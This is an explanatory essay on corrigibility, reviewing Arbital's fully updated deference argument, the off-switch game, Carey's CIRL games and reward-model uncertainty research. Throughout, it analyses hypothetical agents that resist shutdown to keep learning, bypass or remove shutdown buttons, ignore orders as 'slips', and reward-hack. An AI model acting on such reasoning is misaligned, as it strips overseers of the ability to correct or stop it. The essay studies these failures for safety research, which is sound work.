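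Agents that operate a phone show a similar reluctance to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agents could work out some of the missing details from a history of 3,051 past events, but only the user could supply others, such as the size of the party. The best agent obtained about 44% of the details it needed to ask for, and the worst about 11%. The history didn't contain these details, so having learned them can't explain why the agents didn't ask. The experiment is therefore better evidence about overconfidence than about the effect of learning.

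Training may explain part of this. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without being told the goal, argues that the usual method of training language models on human ratings discourages them from asking questions. Raters score single replies, and a reply that attempts an answer tends to score better than one that asks a question. If that is right, a deployed model's low rate of asking isn't good evidence that it has estimated the value of the user's answer to be small.

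Some systems are designed to defer less as they learn. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built agents that keep notes on each user. When a request is ambiguous, the agent first checks its notes and asks the user only if it finds nothing relevant, so each answer it stores removes a reason to ask again. In their example, an agent learns that Kate likes tea when she is sleepy and keeps serving it after she has switched to coffee, because its notes already contain an answer.

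Liang and colleagues prove that questions asked beforehand can't fix this kind of error. An agent that never takes feedback after acting will keep making mistakes for as long as it runs, while one that updates at the first complaint makes at most about one mistake for each change in the user's tastes. They therefore let the user correct the agent after it acts. This works well for drinks, where Kate loses only a cup of tea to the first mistake, but it doesn't protect her from an action that she can't undo.

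## Can the prospect of learning defeat deference before the learning is done?

A machine's reason to defer shrinks as evidence comes in, but it can also shrink because the machine expects more evidence later. If it expects to work out what people want within a month, it has a reason to avoid shutdown today, while it is still very unsure, because a machine that is off can't finish learning or use what it learns.

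*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the former reference website Arbital, argues against relying on uncertainty to keep machines correctable. Much of the later debate starts from this article. The problem is that an agent that has learned all it can about its objective has no further reason to defer. The article adds that the agent can foresee this and resist shutdown before it has finished learning.

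### Five policies, with shutdown the best

The agent in the article has three candidates for its true utility function, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome comes close to the best for all three. The agent also believes that what people do depends on which function is true. If U₂ is true, people pursue their own goal, V₂, and the best they can achieve is fairly good by the standard of U₂. The same is true for U₁ and U₃.

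The agent comes to favour U₁ and starts to act on it. Then it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ was wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each.

Suppose that acting on the true function is worth 0.9 and acting on a false one is worth 0. A compromise between U₂ and U₃ is worth 0.4 if either is true. Shutdown is worth 0.6, because people then pursue their own goal, less capably than the agent would but in roughly the right direction.

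| Policy | What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | Keeps optimising U₁ | 0 |
| π₂ | Switches to U₂ | 0.45 |
| π₃ | Switches to U₃ | 0.45 |
| π₄ | Optimises the average of U₂ and U₃ | 0.4 from the compromise |
| π₅ | Shuts down and leaves things to people | 0.6 |

Strictly, an agent following π₄ would drop the compromise, because betting everything on one of the two functions has a higher average. That raises π₄ to 0.45, which is still less than shutdown. Arbital's general condition for shutdown to win is

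½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Here u is the outcome the agent would reach by optimising the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would reach by pursuing V₂ and V₃. In the example, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.6.

The condition can hold even if people are less capable than the agent and their goals don't exactly match any of its candidates. People have the advantage because they will aim at one target, while the agent has to hedge or guess. That advantage disappears if hedging loses little value. In Arbital's example, U₂ values paperclips and U₃ values staples, and a universe filled half with each probably scores better on average than anything people would do. But hedging gets harder as the number of candidates grows. With ten equally likely functions instead of two, a guess is worth 0.09, while shutdown is still worth 0.6.

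### The sixth policy

Arbital then adds a sixth option, π₆, in which the agent avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about which function is true, and then optimises according to what it has come to believe.

If q is the chance that the agent ends up acting on the right function, π₆ is worth 0.9q, which beats the 0.6 from shutdown whenever q is more than two-thirds. A long list of candidates no longer helps, because the value of π₆ depends on how well the agent can eventually tell them apart, not on how many it started with.

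The evidence needn't be very good. Suppose each observation of people's behaviour points to the true function 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent goes with the majority. After three observations it has a 65% chance of being right, which isn't enough to make avoiding shutdown the better choice. After five it has a 68% chance, which makes π₆ worth 0.61. So an agent that is equally uncertain between U₂ and U₃, and expects to make only five weak observations, does slightly better by avoiding shutdown.

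But 0.6 may be too low a value for shutdown. After switching a machine off, people would probably repair it or build a better one instead of carrying on unaided. If that makes shutdown worth 0.85, the agent prefers to learn for itself only if its chance of success is above about 94%. If the next machine would do as well as this one could at best, shutdown is worth 0.9, and learning first can't be worth more.

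However, the agent values the next machine only as far as it expects that machine to do well by U, while people will build it to serve V. The further apart the agent thinks U and V are, the less the next machine is worth to it. An agent that is wrong about what it is looking for will therefore give the least weight to the prospect of a corrected successor when people most want to build one.

### Making the answer impossible to learn

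A designer might try to block π₆ by making the agent believe that no observation will tell it whether U₂ or U₃ is true. Arbital argues that this also takes away the agent's reason to defer.

Shutdown was attractive because people would do one thing if U₂ were true and another if U₃ were. An agent that believes this can learn which is true by watching people.

Suppose instead that people would behave the same way in both cases, so that watching them reveals nothing. Shutdown can then be worth 0.6 in both cases only if what people do is worth 0.6 under both U₂ and U₃. But that behavior would be a compromise between the two functions, and the best compromise in the example is worth only 0.4. If people can do something that serves both functions well, a more capable agent can probably do something that serves both even better, so it doesn't need to shut down.

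The designer could also give the agent a doubt that has nothing to do with human behaviour and that no evidence could ever settle. People would then be no better guide than chance. If what they do suits the true function half the time and is otherwise worthless, shutdown is worth 0.3, and the agent does better to act on a guess. As in the standard models where an agent can't learn about its reward, it maximises the average of the candidates:

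U_Δ = Σᵢ P(i) × Uᵢ

P(i) is the probability the agent still assigns to Uᵢ after learning everything it can. The average of the Uᵢ, weighted by P(i), is an ordinary fixed utility function, so the agent has the usual reasons to protect itself.

Two agents can therefore be equally unsure and behave differently. An agent that expects to learn the answer tomorrow will wait and watch, while one that expects never to learn it will immediately take the action that looks best on average under its current beliefs. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) suggests that people who hope uncertainty will make an agent cautious are really thinking of the information it expects to gain. The post measures this expected gain by how poorly the agent expects its current beliefs to approximate its beliefs some number of steps later.

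That is awkward for the uncertainty proposal, because expected information also makes π₆ attractive. An agent has no reason to wait unless it expects to learn something, but if it expects to learn a lot, it will want to stay on, even though it will act carefully.

It is also unclear how long the careful period would last. michaelcohen says that expected information gain goes to zero "pretty fast" as an agent follows its chosen policy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the theorem cited for this holds only in the limit and gives no rate. michaelcohen replied that the total gain over all time is probably finite, so the gain at time t shrinks faster than 1/t. But a finite total guarantees that rate only if the gain declines steadily.

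Arbital's dilemma also omits a middle case, in which human behaviour reveals something about the true function but too little for the agent to rely on. If the best evidence the agent could ever collect gave it a 60% chance of being right, π₆ would be worth 0.54 and the agent would still prefer shutdown. People might know things about their own wishes that they can't explain and would show only in how they lived over many years. Proposals to preserve an agent's uncertainty try to keep it somewhere in this range. But a capable agent will look for better evidence than its designers thought of, so the designers have to correctly predict what it won't find.

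### Acting as if it had already learned

Arbital's boldest claim is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will behave as if it had already updated on evidence it has yet to see. If people can predict that the agent will want to run things without them once it has seen all the evidence, an agent at least as good at prediction can predict this too. And a rational agent that expects evidence to raise a probability will raise that probability now.

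The claim that the prospect of learning defeats deference is too strong if it means that the agent already acts on what it will learn. Suppose q is 0.95. The agent's probability for U₂ is equally likely to end up at 0.95 or 0.05, and the agent can't predict which. The average of the two is 0.5, its probability today. An agent with U₂ as its fixed goal would start working on U₂ at once, while the uncertain agent will spend the day watching people and trying not to spoil anything that might be valuable under either function.

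The agent can predict how sure it will be. Either result will give it a 95% chance of being right, making acting worth 0.855 and shutdown 0.6. Since it will prefer to stay on either way, it has a reason to stay on now. It therefore does resemble an agent with a fixed goal in how it treats shutdown, which is the resemblance that matters for Arbital's conclusion about corrigibility.

The agent may resist shutdown even if it is not sure that it will stop needing people. Suppose its investigation is equally likely to reveal the true function or nothing. If it reveals nothing, the agent will still need people, because shutdown will be better than a guess. Investigating first is still the agent's best choice, because it is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The agent will therefore resist shutdown today, but unlike an agent with a fixed goal, it will hand over to people later if the investigation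 fails. However, the agent judges whether the investigation has failed, and its later deference does little to help people who want it off now.

This argument assumes that staying on has no downside while the machine learns. People usually have a reason for pressing the button, and a machine that resists may do damage in the meantime or start a fight that it loses. In the last example, resisting is worthwhile only if the agent estimates the expected loss from these risks at less than 0.15. A machine that learns slowly, or that people could easily overpower, might therefore comply where a stronger one would resist. But Arbital suggests that an agent could make this comparison by reasoning at a high human level, and perhaps even below the human level.

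### How this fits with the off-switch theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that bypassing a rational human is never better than waiting for her. Yet according to Arbital's argument, the policy π₆ is better than deferring, even though it bypasses people.

The two results are compatible because deferring means something different in each. In the off-switch game, a robot that defers proposes a plan and carries it out if the human agrees. On Arbital's list, the agent can defer only by shutting down, and it can't ask whether it may go on learning.

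Suppose the machine could keep watching people, leave the switch working throughout, and submit its plan for approval before acting on it. With q at 0.8, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Shut down now | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act (π₆) | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Learn with the switch working, if people let the agent finish and judge its plan correctly | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 |
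| Learn with the switch working, if people press it at once | 0.6 |

If people let the agent finish, staying correctable is worth 0.12 more than π₆, because they stop the one plan in five that would have been worthless. If people misjudge good and bad plans equally often, staying correctable is still better than π₆ as long as they are wrong less than a third of the time.

The agent also has to expect people to let it finish learning, whereas in Arbital's story the programmers are already on their way to the button. If the agent thinks people are more likely than not to press the switch before it has learned anything, π₆ is again the better option, even if they would have judged the final plan perfectly.

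A human who is rational in the theorem's sense wouldn't press the button. She would see that the agent is likely to find the right function and that letting it learn is worth more than stopping it. So the programmers in Arbital's story must be making a mistake by the standard of the agent's candidate functions, though perhaps not by their own. They may be pressing the button because they can see the agent is about to settle on something they don't want. The theorem excludes that possibility by assuming that the robot and the human have the same utility function.

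Both models also assume that learning leaves the options and the goal unchanged. Neth points out that Good's theorem needs this assumption too. Shutdown removes the agent's later options, so the agent can't use what it learns from its programmers' decision. Neth also notes that a robot's proposals might change what Alice wants, and that the robot might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. An agent that stays on for a long time to learn what people want will have many opportunities to change their preferences.

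### Russell and Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander retold the argument as a short dialogue in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. People try to shut it down. They argue that if it lets them do so, they will fill the universe with things they value, which will at least be the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They answer red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

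The AI needed only one piece of information from people, which it could get with a single question. Alexander chose a ridiculous goal on purpose, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to a machine whose idea of human values is off by 1% or 0.1%.

His post presents the argument as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI raises the objection against CHAI. Alexander also published comments from Russell with Yudkowsky's answers.

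Russell objects to picturing the machine as completely certain of something false. In his proposal, the machine starts with a weak prior over what people want and gradually converges. While it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He says that the paperclip case needs a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours, and that such a case only illustrates the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

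Yudkowsky answers that the machine doesn't have to become certain. He argues that it will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, or when the evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it. He adds that the machine can foresee this moment and will defend itself in the meantime. He is right that certainty isn't required, since an agent with doubts it can't settle acts on the average of its candidate objectives. But it doesn't follow that this average will be bad.

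Russell also applies the off-switch game to π₆. The proposed action is "do nothing, keep observing", and the machine can announce it and leave people free to switch the machine off. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with letting the machine carry on. If it isn't, because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the machine can't be sure that people will allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

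This is a good reply to the claim that learning always requires resistance, but it assumes that the human's refusal shows that observing is bad by the standard of the machine's own goal. The machine in Alexander's story believes that people will refuse because they don't care enough about paperclips, so it wouldn't see a refusal as a reason to stop.

They also disagree about how much it helps to have a machine learn human values instead of having programmers write them down. Alexander complained that this only moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to write the rules for learning and get them right the first time. Russell compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer in your head.

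Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but he denies that such a rule helps with shutdown. If the rule were perfect, it would produce what he calls an aligned "Sovereign", an AI that people would never need to stop. A machine with a flawed rule wouldn't let anyone correct the flaw.

Alexander declines to judge between them, but he thinks the main question between them is whether the AI could end up with a model of human values that is wrong and can't be corrected. If it could, Yudkowsky's position makes sense; otherwise, Russell's does.

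If the prior leaves out people's true utility function but includes one that would give them at least 99.9% of the same utility, Russell thinks a machine that maximised this substitute would probably still do far better for them than they could do for themselves. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects any rule anyone knows how to state to end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about.

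Russell's 0.1% and Alexander's aren't necessarily the same, because Russell's is the utility people lose when a machine maximises the wrong function and Alexander's is the error in the function itself. A function could be right about 999 of the thousand things people need but give no weight to breathable air, and people might lose everything if a machine maximised it. So a nearly correct prior is reassuring only if the remaining errors do little harm when a powerful machine optimises hard, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offers a proof either way.

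### Is it a problem if the machine has learned the right thing?

Shah doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling. In his comments on michaelcohen's post, he says his real objections are that it is hard to guarantee that a prior includes the truth, and hard to make a machine correctly interpret human behaviour as evidence about what people want. If both problems were solved, he thinks it would be fine for the machine to maximise expected utility, even though it would be "aligned but not corrigible" and would prevent people from shutting it down.

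That is reasonable if the machine has learned the right function, even if imperfectly. michaelcohen suggests the agent would need to understand the true function fairly well by the time it stopped learning much, perhaps well enough to identify the best policy. Shah thinks this standard is too high, since a household robot that cleans fairly regularly is fine even if it never works out the ideal schedule.

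If a machine's rule for turning evidence into values is wrong, greater capability only makes the machine better at working out what the wrong rule implies, because it decides what counts as a mistake partly by using that rule. This is an objection to anyone who goes further and argues that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. On that view, either the machine is right that shutdown would be worse for people, so they should want it to stay on, or it is wrong, and more capable machines make fewer such mistakes.

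The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts a limited form of the argument. He thinks it shows that uncertainty doesn't produce corrigibility once a machine has updated on all the evidence, so somebody still has to write down a procedure for learning values that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think this step is very hard and hoped that corrigibility would let them avoid it.

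Christiano is more open to the approach before that limit. As he understands Russell's view, inferring people's goals may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that people would always understand human values well enough for the machines of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a stopgap for a brief period, or if AI has automated much of cognitive science. He also thinks a machine might learn that accepting correction is one of the things people want from it. Such a machine could keep deferring even after it was no longer unsure what else they want.

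## What happens when the machine learns the wrong objective?

Suppose two machines, each with a different owner, are deciding whether to book a hotel. Each machine assigns a 99% probability to the booking being worth 10 to its owner and a 1% probability to it being worth −10. Each also expects its owner to decide wrongly 5% of the time. The incentive to defer is therefore 0.01 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = −0.4, so both machines book without asking. Alice, the first owner, does want the hotel, and her machine has removed the small chance that she would refuse it by mistake. For Bob, the second owner, the booking is worth −10, and letting him decide would have been better for him by 9.5 on average.

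The loss of deference harms Bob but not Alice. Neither machine can tell whether it is harming its owner, because both machines have the same beliefs. Each would calculate a 1% chance that it is wrong.

If machines with these beliefs really are right 99 times in 100, Bob is just unlucky, and not asking is still the best policy. A machine that is wrong much more often than it estimates is a bigger worry. The usual cause is misspecification, an error in the machine's model such as a wrong reward formula or a prior that excludes the truth. More evidence may not help, because the machine uses the faulty model to interpret it.

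### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) uses a series of small games to show how this can happen. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games. As in Milli and colleagues' model, a human gives orders and a robot uses them to learn a hidden number, θ, that determines what she wants. In Carey's games, however, the robot's formula for turning θ into reward may be wrong.

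The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot has the correct formula for the risky option with probability 0.9. Otherwise, a sign error makes its formula 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that its formula might be wrong.

| Option | Value if θ = 0 | Value if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
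| Risky, by the correct formula | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, by the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the correct formula learns θ from the human's order and does what she wants. A robot with the faulty formula takes the risky option whatever she orders, because that option scores higher under its formula for both values of θ. In the 5% of games where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. She can never earn more than 2 in a game, so the other 95% of games can't make up for this loss. Even if she always gives the right order, the game's expected value to her is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

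Carey then lets her order the robot to shut down after it has set out on the risky path. Shutting down gives a reward of 0, but the faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order.

The faulty robot takes her orders into account, but its model makes them uninformative. It assumes that she gives the best order at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Its formula always ranks the risky option best, so it treats any other order as a random slip, which is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1. Its probability that θ is 1 stays at one half however often she protests, and it expects the risky path to be worth 28.

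A little doubt about the formula would change this. Suppose the robot assigned a 1% probability to the formula with the minus sign and believed that she gives a random order 1% of the time. If she ordered the safe option, the robot would conclude that there was about a 50% chance that the minus sign was right and θ was 1. It would then value the risky option at about −11 and obey. Carey's robot can't reason this way because it assigns the correct formula zero probability.

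The theorems about deference don't cover this robot because, as Carey points out, they assume that the robot has the correct posterior over θ. This robot's posterior is wrong and won't converge on the truth. The 10% error rate and the loss of 50 are invented numbers that make the game a losing one, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors occur. Carey adds that a bad prior can produce the same failure with trivial changes to the games, and that a bad discount rate (the rate at which the robot devalues later rewards) can cause related failures.

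### Hard-coding the shutdown response

A designer could instead build the robot so that a shutdown order takes effect whatever the robot has concluded. Carey tests this design both when the robot can bypass the button and when it can't, and then tries two fixes.

| Version of the game | Value to the human |
|---|---|
| Hard-coded shutdown, no way around the button | 0.9 |
| The robot can go around the button for free | Negative |
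| As above, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | 0 |
| Utility indifference, and going around costs 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Utility indifference, and going around earns 0.01 | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human orders the safe option, then orders the robot to shut down if it heads for the risky one. She earns 1 if the robot is correct, because it obeys the first order, and 0 if it is faulty, because she has to stop it.

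However, the robot accounts for its own hard-coding when it plans. If another path leads to the risky option without passing the button, the faulty robot takes it, because the human might otherwise shut it down by mistake. The robot estimates that this risk lowers its score by less than 0.1 points, but it loses nothing by avoiding the button. The human is then no better off than she was without a button.

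A reward of 100 for shutting down removes the robot's reason to go around. But the correct robot gets the same reward as the faulty one, so both go to the button and shut themselves down, and she gets nothing from either. Soares and colleagues' oversized bonus had the same defect.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, instead uses a balanced bonus, like the one Soares and colleagues describe. In Carey's deliberately naive version, the bonus equals what the robot expects to gain by carrying on once it has reached the button, so it leaves out anything the robot could gain by never going there. If the faulty robot would lose 0.01 by going around the button, it goes to the button and accepts shutdown. If it would gain 0.01 by going around, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button and the human loses her 50. The same calculation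 could lead a robot to remove its own shutdown mechanism, or to build helpers that lack one.

A designer could try to fix this by making the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the robot could gain by avoiding shutdown. The robot would then be indifferent between the two, so its goals would not determine which it chose. The designer could add a rule that the robot follows the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would then follow her wherever it could shut down. Carey thinks this defeats the purpose of giving the robot any autonomy and leaves the problem unsolved.

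### Missing features and extra ones

Milli and colleagues examined a subtler error than a reversed sign, in which the robot is wrong about which features of an action matter to the human. They ran their simulation with robots whose models had too few or too many features.

A robot whose model of human preferences leaves out relevant features obeys less than it would with the correct model, and it can get worse results for the person it serves than a robot that always obeys. Suppose Alice chooses hotels by price and quietness, but Rob the robot's model includes only price. When she orders the quieter, more expensive hotel, Rob can explain her choice only as a mistake, so it books the cheaper one. Further orders may make Rob more certain of how much she cares about price, but it can't learn from them that she also cares about quietness.

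A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it would with the correct model, probably because its additional weights let it find some set of preferences that makes the human's latest order look sensible. It still does better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reaches the maximum advantage, since it can represent the true preferences. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards giving the robot a more complex model.

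They also prove that a robot which acts on an estimate of the human's preferences will never follow an order that no preferences in its model could justify. In their example, a robot scores actions on two features and can choose among three actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative number. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. If the middle action is to do nothing, a robot with this model cannot make sense of an order to stop.

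Errors about how often the human makes mistakes can be less serious. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate takes the same actions even if it has the wrong value of β, the measure of her unreliability. If its β is twice the true value, its estimated weights are twice as large, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically best robot lacks this protection, because β affects how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior. But the result applies only to people whose errors are noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err that way.

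### Can the robot check its own model?

Milli and colleagues propose a test that a robot can run before it starts to overrule the human. For an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should almost always have done so, because a single order is easy to fit. If the share it would have followed is clearly below 100%, its model probably can't represent the human's preferences, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its estimate of those preferences.

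In the simulation, a robot with missing features did better with this test than without it, and a robot with no missing features did equally well either way. The test would also catch Carey's sign error, as long as the robot first had to obey the human for a few rounds. If θ is 1, she keeps ordering the safe option, which the faulty robot would never have chosen, so the robot fails the test and continues to obey.

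Carey objects that the test relies on other parts of the model that may also be faulty. Suppose the human repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one, but the robot's model records both as the same action. During the trial period she always orders the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. When it then starts to act for itself, it performs the bad one every time it decides on "the action". If the good action is shutting down, this robot could ignore shutdown orders indefinitely while recording perfect agreement with her.

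The test can reveal that the robot's model doesn't fit the orders it has recorded, but the robot can't use those records to discover that it recorded the orders wrongly.

### Explaining a protest away

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the off-switch game, considers cases where the game's assumptions fail but the robot's model stays correct. If the game lasts 100 rounds, for example, a robot that hears "shut off" after its first proposal does nothing for a round and then proposes something else, because, like Arbital's agent, it can still gain by learning. The post fixes this by letting the human also answer "wait", so that an order to shut off means no other action is worth staying on for.

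The post finds that failures of this kind are often fairly mild. Its robots don't always shut down when told to, but they typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the human has just rejected. The post suggests that corrigibility may "fail gracefully".

Carey's faulty robot doesn't fail gracefully. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that the post should have focused on misspecification instead of human irrationality, because human errors do little damage if the robot knows exactly how people err and its prior covers their true values. An adviser on the post makes a similar point with the example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask it for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting to such a plain taste, and serve you vanilla.

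An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the AI's theory of your behaviour. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that you prefer vanilla. It expects chocolate lovers always to ask for chocolate, and vanilla lovers to ask for it 10% of the time.

| Requests for chocolate | Probability of vanilla if each false request is a separate slip | Probability of vanilla if the same 10% of vanilla lovers always ask for chocolate |
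|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 9% | 99% |

You can change an AI's mind by repeating your request for chocolate if it thinks the first one was a slip. If an AI instead thinks you have a lasting bias toward asking for chocolate, only your first request gives it any evidence, because a vanilla lover with that bias would keep asking for chocolate too. The two AIs differ in this way even though they have the same prior and assume the same error rate. The assumption of a lasting bias might be right about some people, which makes it hard to rule out in advance.

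The post's main author agrees that errors in models of human behaviour are a severe problem, and thinks they can't be eliminated without fully simulating human minds. She prefers systems that tolerate them, perhaps by remaining uncertain about which model is right.

### Overconfident reward models

The closest thing to a learned objective in current practice is a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of replies and then use to train a language model. A reward model doesn't decide whether people can switch it off, so evidence about reward models bears only on how well machines can detect that they have learned the wrong objective.

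The standard reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) outputs a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that such a model provides no measure of its uncertainty. They recommend replacing the score with a distribution and penalising replies that the model is unsure about. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the corrected score is μ − σ²/2β, where β controls how cautious the correction is. When the model is confident and wrong, σ² is close to zero, so the correction barely changes the score.

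*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of measuring this uncertainty. It calls a prediction confident when the model's ranges of plausible scores for two replies don't overlap, and it penalises methods for predictions that are both confident and wrong. No method was consistently the best. Increasing model size brought diminishing benefits, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. The evidence for this is mixed, because their smaller models were also slightly overconfident when they were sure. The researchers did not test how the measures perform when a language model trains against them.

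Other work suggests that measuring uncertainty helps. In experiments on three preference datasets, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports better calibration and less reward hacking, where a language model finds replies that score well without being good. But such remedies work only if the errors show up as uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a function of the measured uncertainty bounds the size of the reward error, which fails when a model is confident in the wrong objective.

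One popular way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose a reply's true quality is q and every model overrates it by the same amount, h. The scores are exactly what they would be if the reply's quality were q + h and the models had made no shared error. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

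Adding models also doesn't help much when their errors are similar. If the errors of ten equally accurate models have an average correlation of 0.5, Afrin and Shihab's formula gives their average score an error variance of 0.55 times that of a single model. Two such models with independent errors would do slightly better. Checking the scores against one stronger judge can't show how much error the models share, because noise in that judge's ratings looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks, ideally of different kinds, with independent errors.

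A human's order to switch off is an outside check on the objective a machine has learned. If the machine treats the order as a human mistake, it ignores the evidence it needs to detect an error in that objective.

Even good outside checks during training may not determine an agent's objective in situations that training never covers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Krakovna and Kramar's setting, in which an agent reaches a new state where it can be shut down. Most of the reward functions that would have made it perform perfectly in training don't favour shutdown there. If the agent discounts future rewards only slightly, rearranging the rewards of a function that favours shutdown can produce one that favours staying on. The argument depends on the strong assumption that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits, but real training methods may well favour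 some functions over others.

### How much has to work for the button to work?

The adviser who gave the vanilla example also defends CIRL. The adviser agrees that misspecification is a real problem, but says that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. To the adviser's knowledge, CIRL's developers never claimed that it would keep a machine corrigible under errors like those Carey describes.

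That is a fair defence of the off-switch theorem, which is true under its assumptions, but a weaker defence of relying on the theorem for safety. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, including the system that learns what they want. A button that works only when the prior and the reward formula contain no critical errors will fail in many of the situations it is meant for. Designers can't avoid this by making the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, because they would have to approximate the reasoning, and the approximations may contain errors too.

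Carey accepts that some part of the machine has to work, but wants that part to be as small as possible. He proposes a simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the machine. Its code would be short enough for people to verify rigorously. The rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the machine's prior, reward formula or list of available actions is wrong. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Carey's results, likewise calls for further lines of defence even when a machine learns its utility function.

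Verifying the module's code would show that a shutdown command takes effect when it arrives, but not that the rest of the machine will let it arrive. In Carey's games, the faulty robot bypassed a hard-coded button that worked perfectly. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe a value-learning system that meets all his requirements, but he doesn't describe one.

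## Can deference be protected from learning?

A machine has less reason to defer as it learns what the human's decision would have revealed. That reason would last if the human always knew something the machine couldn't find out. Some proposals try to base such a lasting advantage on her private information, the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour, or changing tastes. Others have the machine treat a shutdown order either as a warning it should believe or as a command that takes priority over all its other goals.

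### Information that only the human has

In the off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the proposed action is worth to her, and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) drops both assumptions. Each player sees only part of the situation, but the moves and the shared payoff stay the same. The paper assumes a perfectly rational human and looks for the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff.

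If the human sees everything the robot sees, the robot can always wait for her without losing anything, even if she doesn't know the whole situation. But the robot gains nothing by waiting if it sees everything she does, including her own preferences. A robot that learned those preferences and every relevant fact she has would therefore have no incentive to defer.

The results are more complicated when each player knows something the other doesn't. Suppose an assistant has some code for deleting files on a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

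| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell whether its code is legacy or modern. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. Under the best pair of strategies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she refuses only when the code would crash her computer. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human, which can't happen in the original game.

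If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a robot can always defer if it can pass on everything it has seen. But if the human can pass on everything she has seen, the robot never needs to defer, because she no longer knows more than it does. She has good reason to share what she knows, since the two have the same goal.

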